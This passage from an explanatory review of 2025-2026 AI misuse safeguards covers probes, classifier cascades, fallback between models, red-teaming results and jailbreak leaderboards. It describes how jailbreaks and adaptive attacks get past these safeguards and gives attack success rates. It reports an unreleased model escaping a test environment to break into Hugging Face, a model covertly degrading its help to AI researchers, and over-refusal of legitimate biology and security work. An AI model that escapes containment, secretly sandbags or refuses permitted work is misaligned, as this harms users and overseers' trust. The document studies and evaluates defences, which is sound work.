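| Two-stage cascade | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0050 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

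Anthropic ran the final system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. The company calls this an 87% drop from the 0.38% it had reported for the original classifiers. But an updated version of the old design, which the team built for these experiments, refused only 0.073% of real traffic. The final system's rate is about a third lower than that, and the two intermediate systems had lower refusal rates than the final one.

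Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours, and no attack got all eight questions answered in even half the detail. These results suggest that the final system was about as hard to break as the earlier cascade, with an eighth of the compute. Sharma and colleagues call its robustness the strongest of the four systems, but one vulnerability is too few to establish that. At the cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce fewer than two vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about half the time.

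Sharma and colleagues have published two sets of headline figures for this work. On the poster page for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, they present the cascade without the probe as the finished system and report a 5.4-fold saving, a refusal rate of 0.036% and more than 560,000 red-teaming queries. In the full paper and the abstract in the conference's proceedings, they report the 40-fold saving, the 0.05% rate and the 1,700 hours.

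### Finding a short passage in a long text

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks from the user's input alone. Gemini can process about a million tokens at once, so a prompt may contain only a few harmful lines among large collections of harmless code. The probes use activations from only one layer, in the middle of the network.

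A probe scores every token, and the system must combine these scores into one verdict. The simplest way is to average them. Suppose a harmful request is 10 tokens long, each of its tokens scores 8, every other token scores −1, and the system flags any prompt whose average is above 0. In a 20-token prompt, the average is (10 × 8 − 10 × 1) / 20 = 3.5, so the system flags it. In a 1,000-token prompt containing the same request, the average is (80 − 990) / 1,000 = −0.91, so the system doesn't flag it. In the tests, a linear probe that averaged its scores missed 14% of attacks in short prompts and 99% of those in long ones.

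An attention probe learns which tokens deserve more weight. It computes two numbers from each token's activations, vⱼ for how harmful the token seems and aⱼ for how much it should count:

- score = the sum of exp(aⱼ) × vⱼ / the sum of exp(aⱼ)

This helps less as the prompt gets longer. Suppose each token of the harmful request counts 400 times as much as any other token. In a prompt of 100 tokens, a 10-token request has a total weight of 4,000 against 90 for the rest, so it determines 98% of the score. In a prompt of a million tokens, the rest has a weight of almost a million, so the same request determines only 0.4%. The attention probe missed 10% of attacks in short prompts and 88% in long ones.

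Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax probe takes the highest score instead of an average. It has several heads, each of which learns its own way of scoring tokens, and adds up their maximums:

- score = max(v₁ⱼ) + max(v₂ⱼ) + … , with one term for each head

A single head gives the example request a score of 8 whether the prompt has 20 tokens or a million, because adding harmless text cannot lower the maximum. MultiMax missed only 0.4% of attacks in long prompts.

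MultiMax doesn't average scores across tokens, so a single accidental high score can make it flag a harmless prompt. If one harmless token in a million scored above the threshold, a 1,000-token prompt would have a 0.1% chance of causing a false alarm, and a 900,000-token prompt would have a 59% chance. MultiMax flagged 7.8% of the long harmless prompts, and a version with 20 heads flagged 82%.

The probe the researchers selected for further experiments is a compromise. It moves a window of ten tokens along the text, takes an attention-weighted average inside each window and uses the highest of these averages. If all the weights are equal, one token that scores 8 among nine that score −1 gives an average of −0.1, which the system ignores. Ten harmful tokens in a row that each score 8 still give an average of 8.

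| Way of combining the scores | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average (linear probe) | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Highest moving average (linear probe) | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest average in a ten-token window (selected) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

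The second row resembles the moving average that Anthropic uses, but it is weak evidence about Anthropic's probe, which reads every layer and was trained differently.

Training on long prompts also solves the problem. An attention probe trained this way missed 1.3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts, but its training cost 22 times as much because the activations for such long texts do not fit in the processors' memory. The selected probe was trained on about 3,200 examples, none of them long prompts. Google DeepMind also used AlphaEvolve to search for better designs automatically. AlphaEvolve has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score best. Starting from an attention probe, it tried about 2,500 designs and found a variant of MultiMax by itself.

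### A cascade with two thresholds

Kramár and colleagues combined their probe with a language model by setting two thresholds:

1. If the probe's score is below the lower threshold, the system treats the prompt as harmless.
2. If the score is above the upper threshold, the system flags the prompt.
3. If the score is in between, Gemini 2.5 Flash reads the prompt and decides.

In this design, unlike Anthropic's, the probe can flag a prompt on its own. The language model checks only the prompts for which the probe's result is uncertain. This cascade had a slightly lower error than having Flash read every prompt, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error measure counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare. The margins of uncertainty are wide, so the safer conclusion is that the cascade matched Flash rather than beat it.

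The lowest error came from sending about 8% of prompts to Flash. Sending more increased the error, because the probe correctly classified some prompts that the language model misclassified. This supports Anthropic's finding that probes and text classifiers make different mistakes.

Google has since put probes based on this work into the public versions of Gemini. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a round-up of that month's research, reports that both companies have deployed cascades that start with a probe.

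These savings address the earlier criticism that Anthropic's classifiers used too much computation for the few subjects they covered. Because a probe screens conversations first, the large classifier reads only a small fraction of them. A developer could add a probe for another subject with almost no extra computation, though each new subject would still bring more false alarms.

### Attackers who adapt

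An adaptive attacker knows something about the defence and changes the attack until it works. Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of such attacks, and cite research arguing that this is extremely difficult and perhaps impossible. Their selected probe missed 2.4% of attacks that used known jailbreaks, but 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten to disguise them. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed only 21% of the disguised attacks, although the probe roughly equalled it on the overall measure.

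Anthropic's results look much better than Google's, even though its red-teamers were free to adapt, but Google was guarding against cyberattacks and Anthropic against chemical weapons. Harmless requests resemble harmful ones much more closely in cybersecurity, so a classifier for cyberattacks cannot be as strict. Google also tested single prompts, whereas Anthropic counted only attacks that worked on most of its questions, which are much harder to find.

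Later work on cybersecurity has improved detection rates without removing this problem. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that Reflection AI built for its own model, Beam, to monitor agents over long tasks. Earlier probes were mostly trained with one label for each conversation or turn. Reflection AI instead labelled over a million passages to train its probe to detect where in a task the harm occurs. Ideally, the probe's score rises when a user makes a harmful request and falls if the model refuses, so the system can deliver the refusal.

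The probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3 reading the text, when each monitor's thresholds were set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set. On isolated requests, however, language models did better than the probe when few false alarms were acceptable. The researchers also replayed attacks by an automated red-teamer from Gray Swan, and the probe reduced the share of attempts that succeeded unnoticed from 8.27% to 0.56%. At least one successful attack still went unflagged for 16 of the 88 harmful tasks. The red-teamer also could not adapt its attacks to the probe, because the attacks were replayed.

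### Who can run a probe

A text classifier such as Llama Guard can run anywhere the text is available, so a company that builds a product on someone else's hosted model can add its own. The company normally can't add a probe, which has to run inside the software that runs the model, because the developer's interface returns text and not activations.

This takes some engineering even for a willing operator. Alfano and colleagues built their probe into two widely used programs for serving models. With 64 simultaneous users, the probe reduced the amount of text the system produced by 4.8% when it shared the model's processors and by 0.6% when it had its own. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) offers a free software library for the same purpose. The operator chooses which probes to run, whether a probe can stop an answer or only observe it, and whether a request goes through if a probe fails to respond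 in time.

Someone who downloads an open-weight model to misuse it would not install a probe, because a probe is a separate set of numbers and the model works just as well without it. Circuit breakers at least come with every copy of the weights until someone fine-tunes them away.

Publishing probes alongside open weights could still help companies that want to host those models responsibly. Alfano and colleagues cite monitors for cyber misuse that Goodfire, an interpretability company, built for Kimi K3. But a probe's weights fit the activations of one version of a model. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that an old probe may therefore no longer be valid after the model changes. A developer that hosts its model can test the probe after each update and retrain it if necessary. The publisher of an open-weight model cannot do this for the thousands of modified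 versions that other people make, so a host that fine-tunes the model would have to check the probe itself.

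## April to November 2026: one model released in two forms

By early 2026, probes and classifiers needed so little compute that developers could use them to screen all of a model's traffic. Over the following months, public access to a model began to depend on these safeguards.

In April, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of security teams and companies that run critical software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. The model is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for a wider release, but it released a public model of the same class less than three months later.

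That release, on 9 June, was one model under two names, Claude Fable 5 for anyone and Claude Mythos 5 for vetted users. They have the same weights and differ only in the safeguards Anthropic runs around them. Anthropic lifts these safeguards by subject, so even vetted users still have some of them. Glasswing partners got the model without its cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic planned to give selected biologists a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones.

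This only works on a hosted model, because anyone who held the weights would have Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models accepts that a determined and well-funded state might have a significant chance of using the model's biological skills without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights.

### What the classifiers look for

Fable 5 launched with new classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which here means collecting Claude's answers on a large scale to train a competing model. Anthropic argued that a competitor might release such a model without adequate safeguards. The cybersecurity classifiers use the kind of cascade Anthropic had described in January, which starts with a probe.

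In 2025 Anthropic had defended its biology classifiers by pointing out how narrow they were. For Fable 5 it made them cover most of biology and chemistry. It had begun to worry about well-funded groups doing dangerous research, as well as novices trying to make a known weapon. Its models had also become better at real science. In one test, they predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell better than specialised protein models did. Gene therapy needs this skill, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

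Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could not yet replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new kind of weapon. It called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models.

### Fallback, step by step

When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic calls this fallback. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a help page that also covers the later Fable 5.1 and 5.2, describes how it works in the company's apps:

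1. The classifiers check the user's message and everything else the model reads, including files and search results. Text that the user never typed can therefore trigger them.
2. If they flag the request, the system sends it to an Opus model. Opus 4.8 answers requests about offensive hacking, and Opus 5 answers those about biology and chemistry.
3. The user sees a notice, and the answer carries the name of the model that wrote it.
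4. Opus handles the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back to Fable. Switching back may trigger the classifiers again, because the flagged request is still in the conversation.
5. Opus has its own safeguards, which may block the request as well.

Users can turn off automatic switching, and a flagged request then pauses the conversation. Companies that build products on Fable get a refusal and the reason for it, unless they have set up fallback themselves. No model answers requests that try to extract Fable's private reasoning.

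Fallback protects against misuse only if the second model is much less dangerous than the first. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 wrote a working exploit in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. Opus 5 later succeeded in 52.4%, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1. Opus 5's higher rate is probably why hacking requests still go to the older Opus 4.8. The switch to the second model can also come late in a long task. In another hacking test, Fable 5's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns.

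For someone with an innocent question, fallback is much better than a refusal, because Opus 4.8 was Anthropic's best public model until Fable 5 came out. Each false alarm therefore does less harm, so the developer can tolerate more of them. Anthropic reported at launch that fallback occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. This figure isn't comparable with the 0.05% of queries that its January system flagged, because it counts sessions rather than queries.

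Anthropic charges for some blocked requests to discourage probing, in which an attacker sends many versions of a request to see which ones get through. The charge applies when its biology, distillation or AI development classifiers block a request before the model has produced any output. Anthropic says these classifiers had the lowest false positive rates as of September 2026. It doesn't charge for hacking requests blocked at that stage, presumably because too many honest users would be charged for requests blocked by mistake.

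At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, 100,000 blocked requests of 1,000 tokens each would cost $1,000. This might deter an amateur, but a criminal group could easily afford it. The flags that so many attempts leave on an account are probably a greater deterrent.

### The safety margin

After the launch, Anthropic published the four categories into which its classifiers sort cybersecurity requests.

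| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can better check who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
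| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, log analysis, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, though some blocks will occur by mistake |

Anthropic deliberately sets the threshold low enough to catch requests that are probably harmless. It calls the harmless requests caught this way the safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the margin for Fable 5 was much larger than for any earlier model.

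An invented example shows how a margin helps against jailbreaks. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 1, plainly worded harmful requests score at least 0.8, and a good jailbreak lowers a request's score by 0.3. With a threshold of 0.7, a jailbroken harmful request can score 0.5 and get through. A threshold of 0.4 stops it. The jailbreak still works on requests that would otherwise have scored between 0.4 and 0.7, but these are mostly harmless. The drawback is that the lower threshold also blocks honest users' questions that score between 0.4 and 0.7.

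A wide margin also lets a developer release a model sooner. In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on these safeguards by moving staff from other teams. A more accurate classifier would have needed a smaller margin, but the company preferred to release the model early and reduce the false alarms afterwards.

### Red-teaming before release

Anthropic's internal test uses another AI model as the attacker. The attacker has up to 400 turns to get the guarded model to complete a short hacking task, and it can go back and try again when it is blocked. The attacker succeeded on 73% of tasks against Opus 4.7, 57% against Opus 4.8 and 5% against Fable 5. Some of these tasks were simple and had legitimate uses, so Anthropic did not regard the 5% success rate as a serious weakness.

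The system cards for Fable 5 and its September successor, Fable 5.1, also report tests by outsiders. Several of these testers attacked Opus 4.8, running with nearly the same safeguards, instead of Fable itself.

| Safeguards | Testers | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Public bounty, on Opus 4.8 | About 100,000 attempts | No universal jailbreak, and two that each worked on one fairly simple task |
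| | Private bounty | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
| | UK AISI | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single hacking questions within hours, and later some steps of longer attacks |
| | Trajectory Labs, mostly on Opus 4.8 | Five days to adapt an earlier jailbreak | A working exploit for one Firefox flaw |
| Fable 5.1 | Trajectory Labs | 74 hours, 6,500 requests | No complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, and four with a weaker model's help |
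| | 10a Labs | 6,700 prompts | Nothing an attacker could use as a weapon |
| | Gray Swan's automated attacker | 200 harmful or dual-use questions | Useful information on two, both dual-use |

The bounty figures may overstate the safeguards' strength because participants, unlike real attackers, could not fully automate their attacks or return to an earlier point after a block. Another outside partner tried 30 published jailbreaks on Fable 5 and got no harmful answers to single requests, whereas UK AISI's specialists got such answers within hours. Resistance to published jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence of resistance to experts. UK AISI had not made long attacks work reliably by the time of release, but its testing was still under way.

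Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and planned to patch any universal jailbreak that became public. That is a modest standard for preventing hacking, because a criminal may need only a short period of access and can profit from it.

Fable 5.1 also depended more than Fable 5 on the safeguards around it. Without Anthropic's system prompt, it handled 94.7% of plainly harmful requests safely, compared with 96.9% for Fable 5. With the prompt used on Claude's website, both handled about 99.5% safely. Anthropic says that in many of the additional failures, the model discouraged drug use but gave too much practical detail.

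### The safeguard that users could not see

Fable 5 had one more safeguard at launch, aimed at people building advanced AI models. It made Fable 5's answers less useful, for example by altering the prompt or the model's activations. Unlike the other safeguards, it did not switch models or notify the user. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the passage disclosing this in the 319-page system card. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

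The company reasoned that AI models had started to speed up AI development, and that other developers might build equally dangerous models without equivalent safeguards. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models.

Researchers objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert called the policy "appalling", while Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage". Ball thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for the work it was hindering others from doing, which would widen its lead without stopping progress.

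The secrecy also harmed people whose requests were not flagged. Nobody outside Anthropic could know whether they were in the 0.03%, so everyone in the field had reason to doubt the model's help. When an experiment failed, a researcher could no longer tell whether the idea was bad or the assistant had given less help than it could. Someone wrongly flagged by a visible safeguard can at least complain or use another tool.

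Anthropic reversed the policy the day after the launch and apologised. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and Fortune (2026) reports that companies using the programming interface would also receive a reason. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's unusually frank explanation. According to the company, attackers can learn from a visible block where the boundary lies, so the safeguard has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible safeguard gives them no such signal, so it can be narrowly targeted, with few false positives. Anthropic had chosen invisibility to release the model quickly, and now called that "the wrong tradeoff".

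In practice, a visible safeguard needs a wider margin, so the reversal probably meant that more AI developers would be interrupted, though they would know it was happening. It did not resolve Howard's objection, and Willison wanted Anthropic to drop these refusals altogether. Anthropic has no obvious commercial reason to block a biology question, but with requests about AI development it was deciding how much help its competitors could get.

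### The June suspension

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both models. Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit the flaw. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone.

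On 26 June, the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days offline. Bove (2026) calls the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also raises more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) attributes this verdict to Anthropic's account, not to a statement by CAISI.

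Anthropic argued that the bypass had never been dangerous. It found that several weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. On this account, the jailbreak had reached only into the safety margin, and the government had withdrawn a model worldwide over work that a freely downloadable model could do.

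That is a good argument about this particular bypass, but officials had no agreed way to judge how serious it was. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It rates a jailbreak from 0 to 4 according to four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different attacks it works for
- how much effort it takes to turn it into a real attack
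- how easily an attacker could find it

A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets an overall rating of 0, whatever its other scores. If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon finding would probably be rated 0. The proposal is sensible, but it comes from companies that would benefit from a high threshold for government action. Its first criterion also depends on what other models can do, so each capable open-weight release would lower the rating of the same jailbreak of a hosted model.

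### Biologists and the August change

At launch, Fable 5 sent almost all biology questions to Opus. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thought Fable 5 was clearly the best model available but called the range of blocked biology questions sometimes "comically" broad. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that harmless requests triggered the safeguards and that some sessions stopped partway through a task.

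Professional biologists have a more serious complaint, and the best evidence for it is in Anthropic's launch post. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had made parts of the company's drug design work about ten times faster, that nine of 14 protein targets had yielded strong candidates, and that its scientists preferred the new model's hypotheses to those of Opus-class models about 80% of the time. If these figures are roughly right, sending a biologist to Opus is a real loss, both for the biologist and for patients who might have had a treatment sooner. The first programme for vetted biologists was to enrol only a small number of researchers.

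Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) replies that useful and dangerous biology often involve the same work. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from studying toxic parts of snake venom. People with bad intentions can present their work as ordinary research, and US intelligence agencies believe that several states probably have active biological or chemical weapons programmes. Anthropic adds that waiting for a precise classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

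In August, Anthropic narrowed the classifier. It consulted outside experts, rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, this reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and coursework now usually reach Fable 5, which suggests that much of the original blocking was necessary only for speed, not for safety.

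The change did little for specialists. Fable 5 still passes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic says Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research. The student with the dying virus would still get her answer from Opus 5. Her case would not count as a false positive, because Anthropic uses that term only for blocked uses that the classifier is not meant to block. The classifier could therefore have a low false positive rate in biology and still block most of what a virologist asks.

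She can prove who she is through the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives approved professionals access to Mythos with more permissive biology safeguards. Vetting supplies context that a classifier lacks, but it favours people whose institutions can vouch for them. Someone who stole or misused an approved account would also get past the strictest safeguard.

### Security defenders

In *The safety penalty* (2026), David Bianco of Cisco Talos, a security research group, argues that safeguards mainly slow down defenders. Defenders have to study malware and exploits to stop them, so their requests resemble an attacker's. When a model refuses to help during an attack, they have to go back to working by hand. Attackers can choose an open-weight model that doesn't refuse.

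Bianco's best evidence is an incident in July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. When Hugging Face tried to investigate, its usual hosted model, which Bianco doesn't name, refused to help. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, but lost time doing so. Most organisations could not have switched during an emergency. Bianco recommends that security teams record how often their models refuse and keep a backup model that won't refuse.

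Anthropic's categories already treat incident response and malware analysis as benign, so blocks on this work are errors by its own standard. Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, made fewer of these errors. It also lets anyone look for flaws in source code, which defenders usually have and attackers often don't. It still blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs, although a company checking software it has bought may have only the compiled version. In Anthropic's tests on real traffic, Fable 5.1 blocked far less defensive coding than Fable 5 but more than Opus 5.

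Anthropic also offers defenders two ways around the general safeguards. The Cyber Verification Program relaxes them for approved users, at first on Opus and later on Mythos 5.1. Claude Security uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a customer's code and suggest patches, which a person then reviews. Any enterprise customer can use Claude Security for this defensive task, but it doesn't let them direct the model freely.

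Bianco is most convincing about routine work, where open models are good enough for attackers and defenders alike and blocking a hosted model achieves little. His argument is weaker for the hardest attacks, because the strongest hosted models were far better than Kimi K3 at exploiting Chrome's flaws in the July tests by the British and American institutes. An attacker who switches to an open model gives up that ability. The safeguards therefore make the hardest attacks more difficult, but they also harm defenders whose requests are refused in the middle of an incident.

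### OpenAI's different default

By November, OpenAI was also releasing models with advanced hacking skills. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that the company rated both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI says each model and its safeguards must pass one safety review before employees use the model outside the research environment and another before the public can use it. It held back some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its standards.

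Anthropic starts everyone on strict settings and relaxes them for people it has vetted, so its mistakes mostly affect honest specialists who have no approval yet. OpenAI relies more on an account's history and applies its stricter refusal policy only to accounts that seem risky. This restricts fewer of those specialists but lets a patient attacker with a clean record do more.

A stricter refusal policy also leaves the more capable model in the conversation, where a jailbreak may still give the user access to its full capabilities. After a fallback, even a completely successful jailbreak gives the user access only to Opus's capabilities.

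## July to December 2026: outside tests of the safeguards

In the second half of 2026, several independent testers published comparisons of different developers' models under the same conditions. Much of the evidence about Claude's and ChatGPT's safeguards comes from tests that Anthropic and OpenAI ran themselves or arranged before a release. Each company chose its own questions, attacks and definition of success, so its results could show that a model was better protected than its predecessor, but not how it compared with a rival's model.

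### Rates, hours and dollars

The most common measure is the success rate per attempt, the share of attacks that get a harmful answer. Testers can calculate it automatically for dozens of models, but real attackers keep going after a refusal. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* tested 15 hosted models with both single messages and longer conversations. Single-message attacks succeeded about equally often against Claude Opus 4.5 (2.2%) and GPT-5.4 (2.7%), but when the attacker could continue the conversation, the rates were 11.2% and 24.7%. Gemini 3 Pro's rate rose by more than 54 percentage points, while the rates for all three versions of Amazon's Nova fell. A rate per attempt also doesn't show whether the successes came from one method that works on a whole subject or from many that each worked once.

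UK AISI, whose work with developers Davies describes in *State of Jailbreaks*, instead counts the hours its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. According to Computer Weekly, the institute reported in December 2025 that this time had risen from minutes to several hours over successive models. Its experts had still broken every system they tested. This measure reflects persistence and skill, but the result depends on a few people and on how much the developer tells them about its safeguards. It also covers only the time needed to find a jailbreak, and copying a published one can take far less.

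FAR AI, which had already tested safeguards for Anthropic and OpenAI, estimates how much an attacker would spend to break a model's safeguards. This estimate is easy to compare with an attacker's budget, such as the $30,000 limit that Clymer and colleagues assumed for a novice. But it applies to an attacker who already has FAR AI's software. *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a Cognitive Revolution interview with FAR AI's head, Adam Gleave, describes the cost as credits for using the models. A model with a higher price per token could therefore look harder to break even if its safeguards were no better.

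### FAR AI's leaderboard

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), published by FAR AI on 29 July, compared four hosted models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. The team collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, public code and online forums, and adapted them because developers often block the exact published wording. These techniques can form more than 100 million valid combinations. The team drew 1,000 of them at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

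The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Each domain had 72 requests. Half of them asked for technical details with little legitimate use, and the other half made a harmful purpose obvious. Trying every combination on every request would have been too expensive, so the team worked in three stages:

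1. It tried all 1,500 combinations on eight requests in each domain. A combination went forward in a domain if it worked on at least half of them.
2. It tried the remaining combinations on 24 new requests in the domain, again keeping those that worked on at least half.
3. It tried the survivors on all 72 requests. A combination that worked on over 75% of them in at least one domain counted as a universal jailbreak.

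| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert-guided combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

More than three-quarters of the red-teamer's combinations were universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.5, and nearly half were against Gemini 3.1 Pro, although the red-teamer had not tailored them to either model. Random search and expert guidance mostly succeeded in the same domains, which suggests that the expert was exploiting the same weaknesses as random search, but more efficiently.

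Timm and colleagues relied on automated graders, which counted an answer as a success only if it was helpful and relevant and contained at least half of the harmful details on a prepared list. People checked 600 answers and found that the graders had wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes. If the graders missed that share of a perfect attack's successes, the attack would score about 76%, barely enough to count as universal. In biology, the graders missed about a third of the real successes, so a perfect attack would score about 67%, too low to count as universal. The strongest attacks may produce answers that are easier to recognise, but the biology counts are still probably too low.

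This affects the one improvement that FAR AI found in Grok. Expert-guided attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology in the earlier Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 did about as badly or worse. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR AI's launch post, says $58 was enough to get harmful information from Grok "across every domain we tested". That overstates the result, because an attack counted if it worked in just one domain. For cyberattacks alone, the price was $24.

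Testers also found no universal jailbreaks in Anthropic's and OpenAI's older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so the difference between companies was not limited to one release. F5's *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026), a security company's monthly review of AI models, likewise ranked Claude Fable 5 first for security in August and Grok 4.5 last.

The graders did not check whether the answers were accurate or would have helped anyone make a weapon. In the tests for *Constitutional Classifiers++*, some jailbreaks had made Claude Opus 4 much less competent, so a successful attack would be less useful. Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this effect disappeared as models became more capable.

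### What finding nothing proves

If a share p of all the combinations would work on a model, the chance that 1,000 random combinations all fail is:

- (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰

If 0.3% of such attacks worked, the chance of seeing no successes in 1,000 independent trials would be about 5%. Seeing none therefore gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.3% on the share that work. With 100 million combinations, that bound still allows for 300,000 that work. An expert would also find them faster than random search does. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the red-teamer's combinations were about 26 times as likely to be universal as the random ones.

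The bound applies only to combinations of the 67 techniques. Timm and colleagues excluded all attacks that change repeatedly in response to the model's answers. They acknowledge that such attacks can be especially effective against the best-protected models, but running them on hundreds of requests would have been too expensive.

Other evidence suggests that this exclusion matters a great deal. In June the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence tested Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with automated attacks on 7,826 harmful requests. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) reports that both models resisted most of the attacks, and that most of those that succeeded were adaptive. Requests with a fixed disguise almost never worked. An extended version, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), added Fable 5.1 and counted an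 attack as successful only if at least four of five AI judges agreed.

FAR AI and UK AISI both tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which allows a more direct comparison. The model resisted all 1,500 of FAR AI's combinations in mid-July, but UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before its release. Penligent, a security company that summarised OpenAI's report on the model, notes that UK AISI developed some of these attacks within hours and had extensive information that ordinary users do not get. OpenAI may also have fixed some of the weaknesses before FAR AI's test. Callahan (2026), in *Every Agent Built on GPT-5.6 Inherited the Ability to Find and Exploit*, reports that the jailbreaks went beyond simple questions and let the model develop exploits by itself.

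These results are compatible. FAR AI showed that an amateur using a collection of known techniques would probably fail against GPT-5.6 Sol, while UK AISI showed that well-informed specialists could succeed. In February 2026, UK AISI reported that skilled testers with automated tools had broken even the best-defended layered systems.

### Separating the model from the system

A test of a hosted model usually records only whether an attack worked. It doesn't show whether the model refused or a classifier blocked the request, although this determines how much protection would remain if one of them failed.

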